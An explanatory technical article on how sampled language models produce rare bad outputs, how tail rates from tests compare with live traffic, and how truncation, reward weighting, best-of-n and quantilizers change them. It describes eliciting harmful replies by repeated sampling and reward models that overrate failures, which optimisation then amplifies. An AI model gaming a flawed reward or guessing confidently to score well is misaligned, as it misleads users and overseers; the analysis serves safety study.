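# Rare low-quality outputs from sampling-based generators: causes, measurement, and whether benchmark rates predict live rates

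## What a tail rate is, and why rare failures matter at scale

A sampling-based generator produces each output by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind, and many image and speech generators work the same way. Because the output is random, even a generator that almost always answers well occasionally answers badly. Developers look for these failures before release by running the model on a test set, usually hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular chatbot answers billions of messages a day. Does the failure rate on the test set predict the rate among users?

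### How a model draws a completion

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it replies, including the operator's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model uses the prompt to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit. The text generated from a prompt in one run of this process is called a completion.

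Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. After the words "The capital is", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and "Sydney" 0.015 (the numbers are invented), with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. The software then draws "Sydney" about three times in two hundred. When it does, every later probability depends on text that contains the mistake, so the reply may well go on to describe Sydney's harbour. The same model could have answered the same question correctly a minute earlier.

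In symbols, the probability of a whole completion y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Greedy decoding removes the draw by always taking the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply, apart from small numerical quirks. Testing only the greedy reply can miss harmful outputs that the model produces under repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with safety training. Under greedy decoding, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply.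 When they drew 10,000 completions per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

### What counts as a failure

"Low quality" can mean incoherent, false, deceptive or harmful. The quality threshold is the level below which a completion counts as low quality, and the grader is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a completion falls below it. Angell and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model as the grader. It scored each reply for harmfulness at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. If they had used a cutoff of 0.5 on the same replies, every count would have been the same or higher.

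The choice of what to look for matters as much as the cut-off. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know how often a model would give out instructions for making dangerous chemicals such as chlorine gas. They used several stand-ins for that event. One was the probability of a particular harmful sentence, another the probability of the telling keyword within that sentence, and a third the chance that the keyword turned up anywhere in a freely drawn reply. The keyword within the sentence is more probable than the whole sentence, so the "failure rate" moves with the stand-in. (Graders also make mistakes, and their mistakes weigh most when true failures are few.)

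Once the threshold and grader are fixed, each prompt x has a failure probability p(x), the chance that one completion falls below the threshold. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it the query risk. A single completion shows only whether that attempt failed, so estimating p(x) directly requires sampling many completions of the same prompt. The probability also depends on the prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

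The tail rate is the average of p(x) over a stated set of prompts, which is the expected share of completions below the threshold. For example, three prompts with failure probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.03 have a tail rate of 0.01. The tail rate is called the benchmark rate when the prompts come from a test set and the live rate when they are real users' requests. The live rate weights each prompt by how often users send it.

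The words "over a stated set" are easy to skip and cause a lot of confusion when skipped. Take a model that fails on 1% of requests for weapon instructions. If one message in 100,000 is such a request, those failures make up one in ten million of all completions. Both figures are correct, and they differ by a factor of 100,000 because the denominators differ. (Test prompts and live prompts differ in other ways too, so a benchmark rate cannot simply stand in for a live one.)

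### Three things called "the tail"

People who talk about a model's tail may mean its average failure rate over all traffic, the few prompts on which it fails very often, or how bad its worst outputs are. A model can do well on one of these measures and terribly on another.

Jones and colleagues keep the first two apart with three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among n prompts.
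- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds some chosen level, so that a prompt counts only if it produces the failure routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets a single completion: 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)).

If each of 100,000 prompts has p(x) = 0.001, the worst-query risk is only 0.001. Yet sampling one completion per prompt will produce about 100 failures, and the aggregate risk is almost 1. A developer who looked only for the most dangerous prompt would miss this aggregate risk.

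None of the three measures captures severity, because each starts from a yes-or-no label. A reply that gives half of a recipe for a poison counts the same as one that gives all of it, if both cross the threshold. To account for severity, a researcher has to count a more serious behaviour or score the severity of the failures separately.

### From a rate to a daily count

Let ε be the tail rate and n the number of completions. The expected number of failures is nε. If the prompts are independent draws from the same traffic, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. One completion of a randomly chosen prompt fails with probability ε, since ε is the average of p(x), so all n pass with probability (1 − ε)^n. How the failures are spread across prompts does not affect the calculation.

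The expected number of failures, nε, is close to the chance of at least one failure only when nε is well below 1. Angell and colleagues treat the two as the same in a footnote about a service with a million queries a day and a failure probability of one in a million. The expected count is 1 a day, but the chance of seeing any failure on a given day is about 63%, because some days bring two or three and others none. That figure also assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be. A news story may lead thousands of people to send nearly the same prompt on the same afternoon, and if that prompt is prone to failure, the failures arrive in a burst, though the long-run average is still nε.

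For ChatGPT, 3 billion a day is a cautious round number for n, assuming one completion per message. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, over 330 million of them from the United States. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item relaying CNBC, gave more than 3 billion a little later that summer. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but gives shares and rankings, not a newer daily total. The present figure is probably higher, if only because people use the product more as they get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

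| Tail rate | Chance of seeing any failure in 1,000 completions, one per prompt | Expected failures in 3 billion completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 3 |

The table assumes that the test prompts and the live prompts have the same tail rate, which favors the test. Even so, a model that fails once in 10,000 completions would get through a 1,000-prompt test without a failure about nine times out of ten, then produce some 300,000 failures a day in live use. Jones and colleagues make the same point about evaluation in general, that a test can miss a failure purely because it has too few prompts, even when those prompts come from exactly the right distribution.

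### Two products with the same tail rate

The tail rate doesn't show how failures are distributed over prompts, and this distribution affects what a test can find. Consider two imaginary products, Even and Lumpy, that both have a tail rate of 1 in 10,000. In Even, every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. In Lumpy, one prompt in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never fail.

A tester picks 1,000 prompts at random from the traffic and draws one completion for each. For Even, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. For Lumpy, the tester sees a failure only if the sample includes a bad prompt, which has the same probability, so the tester cannot tell the two products apart this way.

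Now the tester samples 100 completions for each of the 1,000 prompts. Even has 100,000 chances to fail, so its probability of at least one failure rises to 99.995%. Lumpy's probability stays at 9.5%, because if the sample contains no bad prompts, Lumpy gives only good answers however many times the tester repeats them. Using 100,000 different prompts once each would have raised the probability to 99.995% for both.

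The general rule comes from the variance of the estimated tail rate. With m prompts and k completions of each, it is

Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk)

where Var(p) measures how much p(x) differs between prompts and E[p(1 − p)] averages the randomness within each prompt. Repeats enlarge k and so shrink only the second term. For Even the first term is zero and repeats are as good as fresh prompts. For Lumpy the second term is zero and repeats are wasted. A tester who wants only the average should therefore prefer fresh prompts when they cost no more than repeats, and should keep repeats for learning about p(x) on particular prompts.

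A user who gets a bad answer from Even can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, but a user who enters the bad prompt in Lumpy will get a bad answer on every retry. An attacker who wants the failure needs nearly 7,000 attempts on Even for a 50% chance of getting it, but on Lumpy only has to learn the bad prompt, which works every time. Lumpy is easier to fix, though, because its developer can find that prompt and patch it, while Even's failures aren't tied to any particular prompt.

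Real models seem to have some of Even's background risk and some of Lumpy's bad spots. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with failure probabilities above zero but below 0.01. They also report that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the prompts with the highest failure probabilities.

### When a frequency is unacceptable

The acceptable failure rate depends on the kind of failure, most obviously on its severity. A reader who gets a garbled sentence loses a few seconds and has to try again. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service with 3 billion completions a day would produce 300,000 garbled sentences daily, and a developer might reasonably accept that. Usable instructions for making a toxic gas are a far more severe failure. Jones and colleagues note that for high-stakes risks, even a single failure can be catastrophic. At the same volume, a developer who would tolerate at most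 one such failure a year needs a rate below about one in a trillion across all completions.

More traffic produces more failures, but the harm also depends on how serious each failure is. A clinic that sends 1,000 requests a day to a model with a tail rate of 1 in 10,000 should expect a failure every ten days, or about 36 a year. If each failure is a wrong drug dose, those 36 may well be worse than a whole day of garbled sentences on the large service. Total harm grows with total traffic, but each person's risk depends on their own use. Someone who sends ten messages a day at that rate has roughly a 31% chance of getting at least one failure within a year, whether the service has a thousand other users or a billion. A limit on the yearly count alone would therefore let a small service expose each user to a much higher risk than a large one could.

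Who is exposed also matters. A programmer who reads generated code before running it will catch some failures that a patient reading medical advice at home will not. Sometimes the person at risk never used the system, as with anyone standing near the chlorine gas. The average failure rate can also be low while a small group sees frequent failures. Suppose speakers of one language send one message in every 1,000, and the model fails on 10% of their messages and on nobody else's. The overall tail rate is 1 in 10,000, the same as for Even and Lumpy.

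## Theory: how ordinary sampling produces rare poor outputs

A language model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. At each position, the loss to be minimized is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is 0.69 if P is 0.5, 6.9 if P is 0.001, and infinite if P is zero. Moving 1% of the probability from the good tokens to the others adds only about 0.01 to the loss at each position. So unless a model can identify exactly which tokens never follow a given text, it gets a lower loss by leaving a little probability on every token.

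Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

An idealised account treats a model's next-token distribution as the mixture λP_true + (1 − λ)Q, where P_true is the distribution of real text after the same context, Q is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. With 50,000 tokens and λ = 0.99, Q adds only about 2 in 10 million to each token's probability, but on average one draw in a hundred comes from Q. Real models also have other sources of error. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them. A model computes its probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers (roughly 700 to 1,200 in the models tested), so it can only approximate many distributions.

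*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls this region the "unreliable tail". It consists of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. This is a tail of next tokens, not the tail rate of completions. As an example of the resulting incoherence, the paper gives a news story about stranded whales, sampled without adjustment from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, that mentions the "umidauda", apparently a bird.

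### Compounding over a long reply

Generating a reply means sampling many tokens, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the reply. Then the chance that a 500-token reply fails is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 4.9%. At 2,000 tokens, it is about 18%. To reduce the failure rate of 500-token replies to 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to lower the chance per token to about 1 in 5 million.

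Real models don't meet this calculation's two assumptions, that the risk is the same at every step of every reply and that one bad token always ruins the reply.

Fewer replies fail than the formula predicts when the risk is concentrated in a few of them. If 1% of replies have a 1 in 100 risk at every token and the others have none, the average risk per token is still 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the risky replies fail, so about 1% of all replies fail rather than the predicted 4.9%.

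A bad token also changes the context for everything after it. Hewitt and colleagues give an extreme example with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting phrases in its training text. They mixed in a uniform distribution and sampled. Once a draw fell outside the counted phrases, the model had no counts for the new context, so only the uniform part was left to draw from and the text became a string of unrelated words. GPT-2 doesn't collapse like that because it generalises across similar contexts, but Holtzman and colleagues describe a milder form in which unlikely tokens create a context that makes it hard for the model to return to normal text. The extra bad tokens don't add to the number of failed replies, since those replies had already gone wrong, but they make recovery less likely.

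A model can recover from a bad token. Holtzman and colleagues show a case where random draws let GPT-2 escape a repetitive loop that trapped other decoding methods. If a model recovered from nine bad tokens in ten, the 4.9% would fall to 0.5%. Recovering from a false statement means retracting it, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) notes that a model is unlikely to break off and admit ignorance if its training text contains no such retractions. GPT-2 is a poor guide to how often current chatbots recover, so the 4.9% is an illustration, not an estimate for any product.

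### Temperature and truncation

Operators can shrink the unreliable tail at the moment of drawing. The formula for temperature T is

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A T below 1 sharpens the distribution. Truncation instead picks an allowed set A, sets every other token to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. The common methods differ in how they choose A:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
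- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least m times that of the most likely token.

Suppose a model continuing the text "For lunch she had a bowl of" gives five sensible words a combined probability of 97%, and gives each of 30,000 senseless tokens a probability of one in a million, or 3% in all. These numbers are invented, and the senseless tokens' total share is set high to make the effects visible.

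| Setting | soup | rice | noodles | cereal | chili | 30,000 others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (T = 1) | 50% | 25% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| T = 0.5 | 75.3% | 18.8% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.000009% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 57.5% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 53.8% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 6.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 51.5% | 25.8% | 12.4% | 6.2% | 4.1% | 0 |

A low temperature nearly eliminates draws from the tail, but it also makes chili eight times rarer. Raising the temperature is risky because at T = 1.2 about 20% of draws would be senseless tokens. Min-p looks best here only because its setting happens to suit this distribution. A slightly looser top-p of 0.98 would include 10,000 of the senseless tokens, and top-k at 40 would include 35.

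Holtzman and colleagues point out that no single k suits every context, because the number of suitable next words can range from one or two to hundreds. When k is too large, top-k sampling lets in unsuitable tokens, and rescaling makes them more likely than before. Top-p adapts to the context but can remove suitable words when one word dominates. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other surname. They propose removing a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to how spread out the distribution is.

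### What a threshold can guarantee

Finlayson and colleagues gave a condition under which truncation is certain to remove every token that could not occur in real text. Suppose the model underestimates no token's log-probability by more than δ, so it gives each token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. Then it overestimates no token's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ), and keeping only tokens with model probabilities above that level removes every token whose true probability is zero.

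The possible tokens have true probabilities that sum to 1, so the model must give them a total probability of at least e^(−δ). That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for all the impossible tokens combined.

In the lunch example, suppose only the five sensible words can occur and the model has underestimated each one's probability by 3% of its true value. The guaranteed threshold is then 3%, and all five words survive. But if chili's true probability were 8% and the model gave it 4%, that one underestimate would raise the threshold to 50%, and even soup, at exactly 50%, would not exceed it. Thresholds in actual use are far lower. Hewitt and colleagues suggest considering a cut-off around 0.0009, which the theorem would cover only if the model never underestimated any token by more than about 0.09%. The theorem explains why truncation can work, but it doesn't guarantee that truncation works at the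 settings people use.

Finlayson and colleagues note that thresholds necessarily discard some tokens that occur in real text, and that if a bad token ranks above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one. They also propose a method that uses the model's internal structure to get around the ranking. Even the guarantee that a token has non-zero true probability doesn't ensure good output, because it means only that people sometimes write that token, and people write many false and foolish things.

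### Errors that truncation keeps

Truncation removes improbable tokens, so it helps with falsehoods only when the model assigns them a low probability. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.98, so top-p at 0.95 removes "Sydney". If a model assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, top-k, top-p and min-p all keep it because they always keep the most likely token, and greedy decoding returns it every time.

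Sometimes a model gives no single answer much more probability than the others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If a model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, top-p sampling at 0.9 would keep 329 of them, almost all wrong. Greedy decoding would return the same date every time, but that date would be no more likely to be right than a sampled one.

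### A lower bound on false statements

Some of these errors follow from good prediction itself. Kalai and Vempala prove this for plausible false statements, usually called hallucinations, in a deliberately favourable setting. The training data consist of n documents drawn independently from an unchanging source. Each document contains at most one fact and no falsehoods, and the model writes without a prompt.

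The facts are arbitrary ones, such as who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala assume that false statements of this kind outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s. They also assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives probability z have, on average, probability z in the source. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

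hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, and Mis measures the model's distance from calibration. With n = 10 million documents, an MF of 20%, a million falsehoods for every truth, and γ = 0.01, the last two terms of the bound are 0.03% and 0.2%. A perfectly calibrated model (Mis = 0) therefore hallucinates in at least 19.8% of its outputs of this kind. If Mis is 5%, the bound drops to 14.8%.

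The proof starts from an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is also about a fifth. In the same way, MF estimates how often the source produces a fact that was absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to put about that much probability on unseen statements, because shifting it to the familiar facts would overstate how common those are. But the model can't distinguish the unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than MF. It memorises the facts in its training data and guesses at random among unseen statements, but is useless for anything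 else.

### Adding prompts and "I don't know"

That model had no prompts and no way to abstain, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add both. They compare generating an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Mix valid answers and random wrong ones half and half, and accept an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. They prove that

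error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − V/E − miscalibration

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and the miscalibration is the gap between how much probability the model and the training text each put on answers above the cut-off. For a birthday that the training data never mentioned, the judge can do no better than a coin toss. Half misjudged, times two, means an error rate near 100% on such birthdays.

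Both kinds of misjudgement raise the error rate. If a wrong answer passes the cut-off, the model gives it fairly often, so it adds directly to the error rate. If a right answer fails the cut-off, the model rarely gives it, and the effect is indirect. Calibration requires the model to put as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. The few right answers below the cut-off can account for only a small part of that probability, so the rest goes to wrong answers.

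For arbitrary facts, where each prompt has one correct answer picked at random, this gives a bound that holds with probability at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. Kalai and colleagues say in their introduction that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. Their theorem gives a lower figure because it subtracts a correction from the 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 15.3% for 10 million examples and at least 18.9% for a billion. With only 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than 20%, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

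Ordinary training tends to produce this sort of calibration. If the total probability above the cut-off were too low, scaling it up slightly would reduce the loss, so a model trained to a minimum of the loss should not have this gap. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after this first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning. However, that result comes from multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over whole statements, and they say it may be intractable to measure.

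### Getting below the bound

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by giving up calibration, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kalai and colleagues suggest a more useful model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. That training often favours completions with high reward scores and need not preserve calibration.

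Kalai and colleagues argue that finished chatbots still guess because of how tests are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, so an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected score of −4, compared with 0 for abstaining. Abstaining reduces false statements, but the user still doesn't have the answer, and a grader who counts unhelpful replies as failures would still record a failure.

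Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, link hallucination to "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone won't prevent this. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. The result is limited because the setting counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it, and assumes that no unseen statement is likelier to be true than any other. That assumption doesn't hold for a calculator, which can produce new, correct statements because arithmetic follows rules.

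The original bound has the same limit. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that follow rules or that appear many times in training, such as the titles of published articles. Models do invent article titles, but those errors must have another cause, perhaps limited capacity. They also concede that their setting is simpler than the real world, where the minimum error rate might be lower, for instance because real documents contain several facts each.

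The bound depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, so it differs between kinds of fact. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary. A model could therefore make almost no errors from this cause on a test set about famous people and still regularly invent dates for users who ask about their neighbours.

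## Theory: what weighting samples by reward does to the tail

Developers rarely release a model that has only learned to predict text. They first make its better completions more likely, using a reward, r(x, y), that measures how good each completion is. The reward can come from a rule, such as whether generated code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for chatbots, developers adjust the model to produce completions with higher rewards. They can also leave the model as it is and use the reward to choose among several of its completions.

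A model trained for reward alone would drift towards whatever scores highest, whether or not people want it. Developers therefore penalise the distance between the new distribution π and the reference model π0, which is the model before the adjustment. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), summed over all completions y:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )

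It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The developer looks for the π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π0)

where β is the price of moving away from π0. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all completions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it as r = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z and substitute this for the reward in the objective. The π0 terms cancel, leaving

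β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the reference model π0 as the prior and the reward as evidence about what people prefer. A Bayesian update leaves some probability on every possibility with a nonzero prior unless the evidence rules it out completely. A finite reward never does that, so every completion π0 could produce remains possible under π*.

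### Two reward levels

Suppose every good completion has the same reward and every bad one scores Δ less. "Bad" covers any kind of failure that the reward penalises. If a share p of π0's completions to a prompt are bad, the odds of a bad completion under π* are

p/(1 − p) × exp(−Δ/β)

With p = 1% and Δ/β = 5, the odds fall by a factor of 148, and about 7 completions in 100,000 are bad. Lowering β reduces the rate further but never to zero. Each additional tenfold cut requires raising Δ/β by 2.3.

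The formula applies to each prompt separately, and reward weighting helps least on prompts where the model fails most often. At the same Δ/β of 5, a 50% failure probability drops to 0.67%, but a 99% failure probability drops only to 40%. Of the two imaginary products from earlier, Even would see its failure rate fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 7 in 10 million. Lumpy's rate wouldn't fall at all, because π0 produces no good completions to upweight on the prompts where it always fails. Reward weighting can therefore concentrate a product's remaining failures on fewer prompts, making it more like Lumpy.

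### When the reward overrates a few failures

The calculation so far assumes that every bad completion gets a lower reward than a good one. Suppose the base rate is still 1%, but one bad completion in a thousand gets the same reward as a good one. These completions make up 1 in 100,000 of π0's output. They get the same weight as good completions, so the failure rate can't fall below about that level however small β is.

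Bad completions are more common if the overrated failures score higher than good completions. The table shows the number of bad completions per million. In the last column, the reward for overrated failures is Δ higher than the reward for good completions.

| Δ/β | Reward has no errors | 1 in 1,000 bad completions scored as good | 1 in 1,000 bad completions scored Δ above good |
|---|---|---|---|
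| 0 (no weighting) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,365 | 1,374 | 1,438 |
| 3.5 | 305 | 315 | 639 |
| 5 | 68 | 78 | 1,565 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 182,000 |
| 15 | 0.003 | 10 | 971,000 |

In the last column, the rate first falls to about 640 per million because weak weighting mostly removes ordinary failures, which are far more common than overrated ones. It then climbs as stronger weighting mostly multiplies the overrated failures. At Δ/β = 15, nearly every completion is bad, although only one in 100,000 was overrated before weighting.

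A developer who also uses the reward model as the grader can easily miss this. At Δ/β = 10, that grader would accept all the overrated failures and count only the ordinary ones, reporting fewer than one failure per million completions when the true figure would be 182,000. Measuring the tail rate requires a grader whose mistakes differ from those of the reward.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to select by reward is to draw n completions from π0 and return the one with the highest score. If each completion is bad with probability p and the scorer ranks every good completion above every bad one, the result is bad only when all n completions are bad, which has probability pⁿ. When p is 1%, two draws reduce the probability of a bad result to 1 in 10,000, and four reduce it to 1 in 100 million. Beirami and colleagues use the case p = 50%, where the probability is 1/2ⁿ. For a prompt where p is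 99%, even 100 draws leave a 37% chance of a bad result.

They also derive the exact probability of returning any completion y when no two completions have the same reward. If F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. This depends only on how the scores rank the completions, so scoring a bad completion far above the best good one does no more harm than scoring it just above. The probability of y under π0 is F − G, and Fⁿ − Gⁿ is at most n times that, because best-of-n can return y only if one of the n draws produced it.

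This limit matters when the scorer is wrong. If 1 sample in 10,000 is bad yet scores highest, best-of-100 returns such a sample about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so about 63% of the time. In the table's last column, the failure rate is lowest at three draws, about 31 per million. With more draws, the rate rises roughly in proportion to n, and at n = 1,000 it is back near the original 1%.

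Best-of-n and exponential weighting can differ a lot for rare failures, though they are often treated as two routes to the same distribution. On a prompt with a 1% failure probability, best-of-2 cuts the odds of failure as much as exponential weighting with Δ/β = 4.6. On a prompt with a 50% failure probability, it cuts them only as much as weighting with Δ/β = 1.1, so no single β matches best-of-2 on both prompts if Δ is the same.

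Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that if n grows exponentially with the length of the output, the KL divergence between the two methods' distributions, divided by that length, goes to zero. They assume that each token depends on a fixed length of earlier text and that the total reward is a sum of rewards for neighbouring pieces. The theorem doesn't show that the two methods have the same tail rate, because a small difference per token can add up to a large difference over a whole reply. It also requires many draws, about 22,000 for a 1,000-token reply at a KL allowance of 0.01 per token. For single-step outputs, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the two distributions match exactly only if the rewards follow one particular exponential curve.

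### Limiting how much any completion can gain

A quantilizer limits each completion's gain in probability by design. It ranks all possible completions by reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probability under π0. Completions in the top group become 1/q times as likely as they were under π0, which is the most any completion can gain. The rest become impossible, except that one at the boundary may get something in between. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof of this bound.

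Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer design for AI systems that choose actions. *New paper* (2015), a summary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, states that drawing from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of drawing from the original distribution, and drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times. If each failure has a cost of 1 and every other output has a cost of 0, the tail rate is at most p/q, where p is the base rate of failure and q is the top fraction sampled. A failure with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore reach 1% at q = 0.01, about the same as the worst case for best-of-100.

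That worst case assumes every failure is ranked in the top group. If the ranking is correct, a quantilizer can remove failures completely, which exponential weighting can't. For a prompt with a 1% failure probability, any q up to 0.99 removes them all. If 99% of the completions are bad, q has to be 0.01 or less, and at q = 0.1 the result would still be bad 90% of the time.

Carey also restates Taylor's theorem that quantilizers give the best guarantee of any strategy under certain conditions. The base distribution must already do tolerably well on whatever the reward leaves out, and those missing considerations may make an action much worse than its reward indicates, but better only by a limited amount. If they could also make it better without limit, copying the base distribution would be the only strategy with any guarantee. In Carey's tests on three simulated control tasks, quantilizers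 did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise a flawed reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one.

The bound applies to a single choice. If a system writes ten paragraphs and draws each from the top 10% of candidates, the bounds multiply, so a complete reply could become up to 10 billion times as likely as before. MIRI mentions the related weakness that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

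The KL penalty sets no comparable limit. An Alignment Forum post, *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, places the two approaches in one family. Penalising the average log of the ratio π/π0 leads to exponential weighting, and penalising the log of the largest ratio leads to a quantilizer. The average can stay small even when a few ratios are very large. In the last column of the table, at Δ/β = 10, the overrated failures become about 18,000 times as likely as under π0, but the KL divergence is about 1.6.

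For comparison, Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For n = 100 this bound is 3.6, more than twice as much, but best-of-100 cannot make any completion more than 100 times as likely. A developer who reports only the KL divergence has not shown how much more likely a rare failure might have become.

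### Heavy-tailed reward error

In the table, only bad completions were overrated. Real reward errors can also raise and lower the scores of good completions, and what happens then depends on how the errors are distributed. Write the reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. If X is independent of V, exponential weighting splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

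If the average of exp(X/β) is finite, the error does not affect the distribution of quality under π*. Suppose quality is standard normal and "bad" means the worst 1%. The share of bad outputs falls to about 0.04% at 1/β = 1 and about 8 in a million at 1/β = 2, however noisy the reward is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises average quality without bound.

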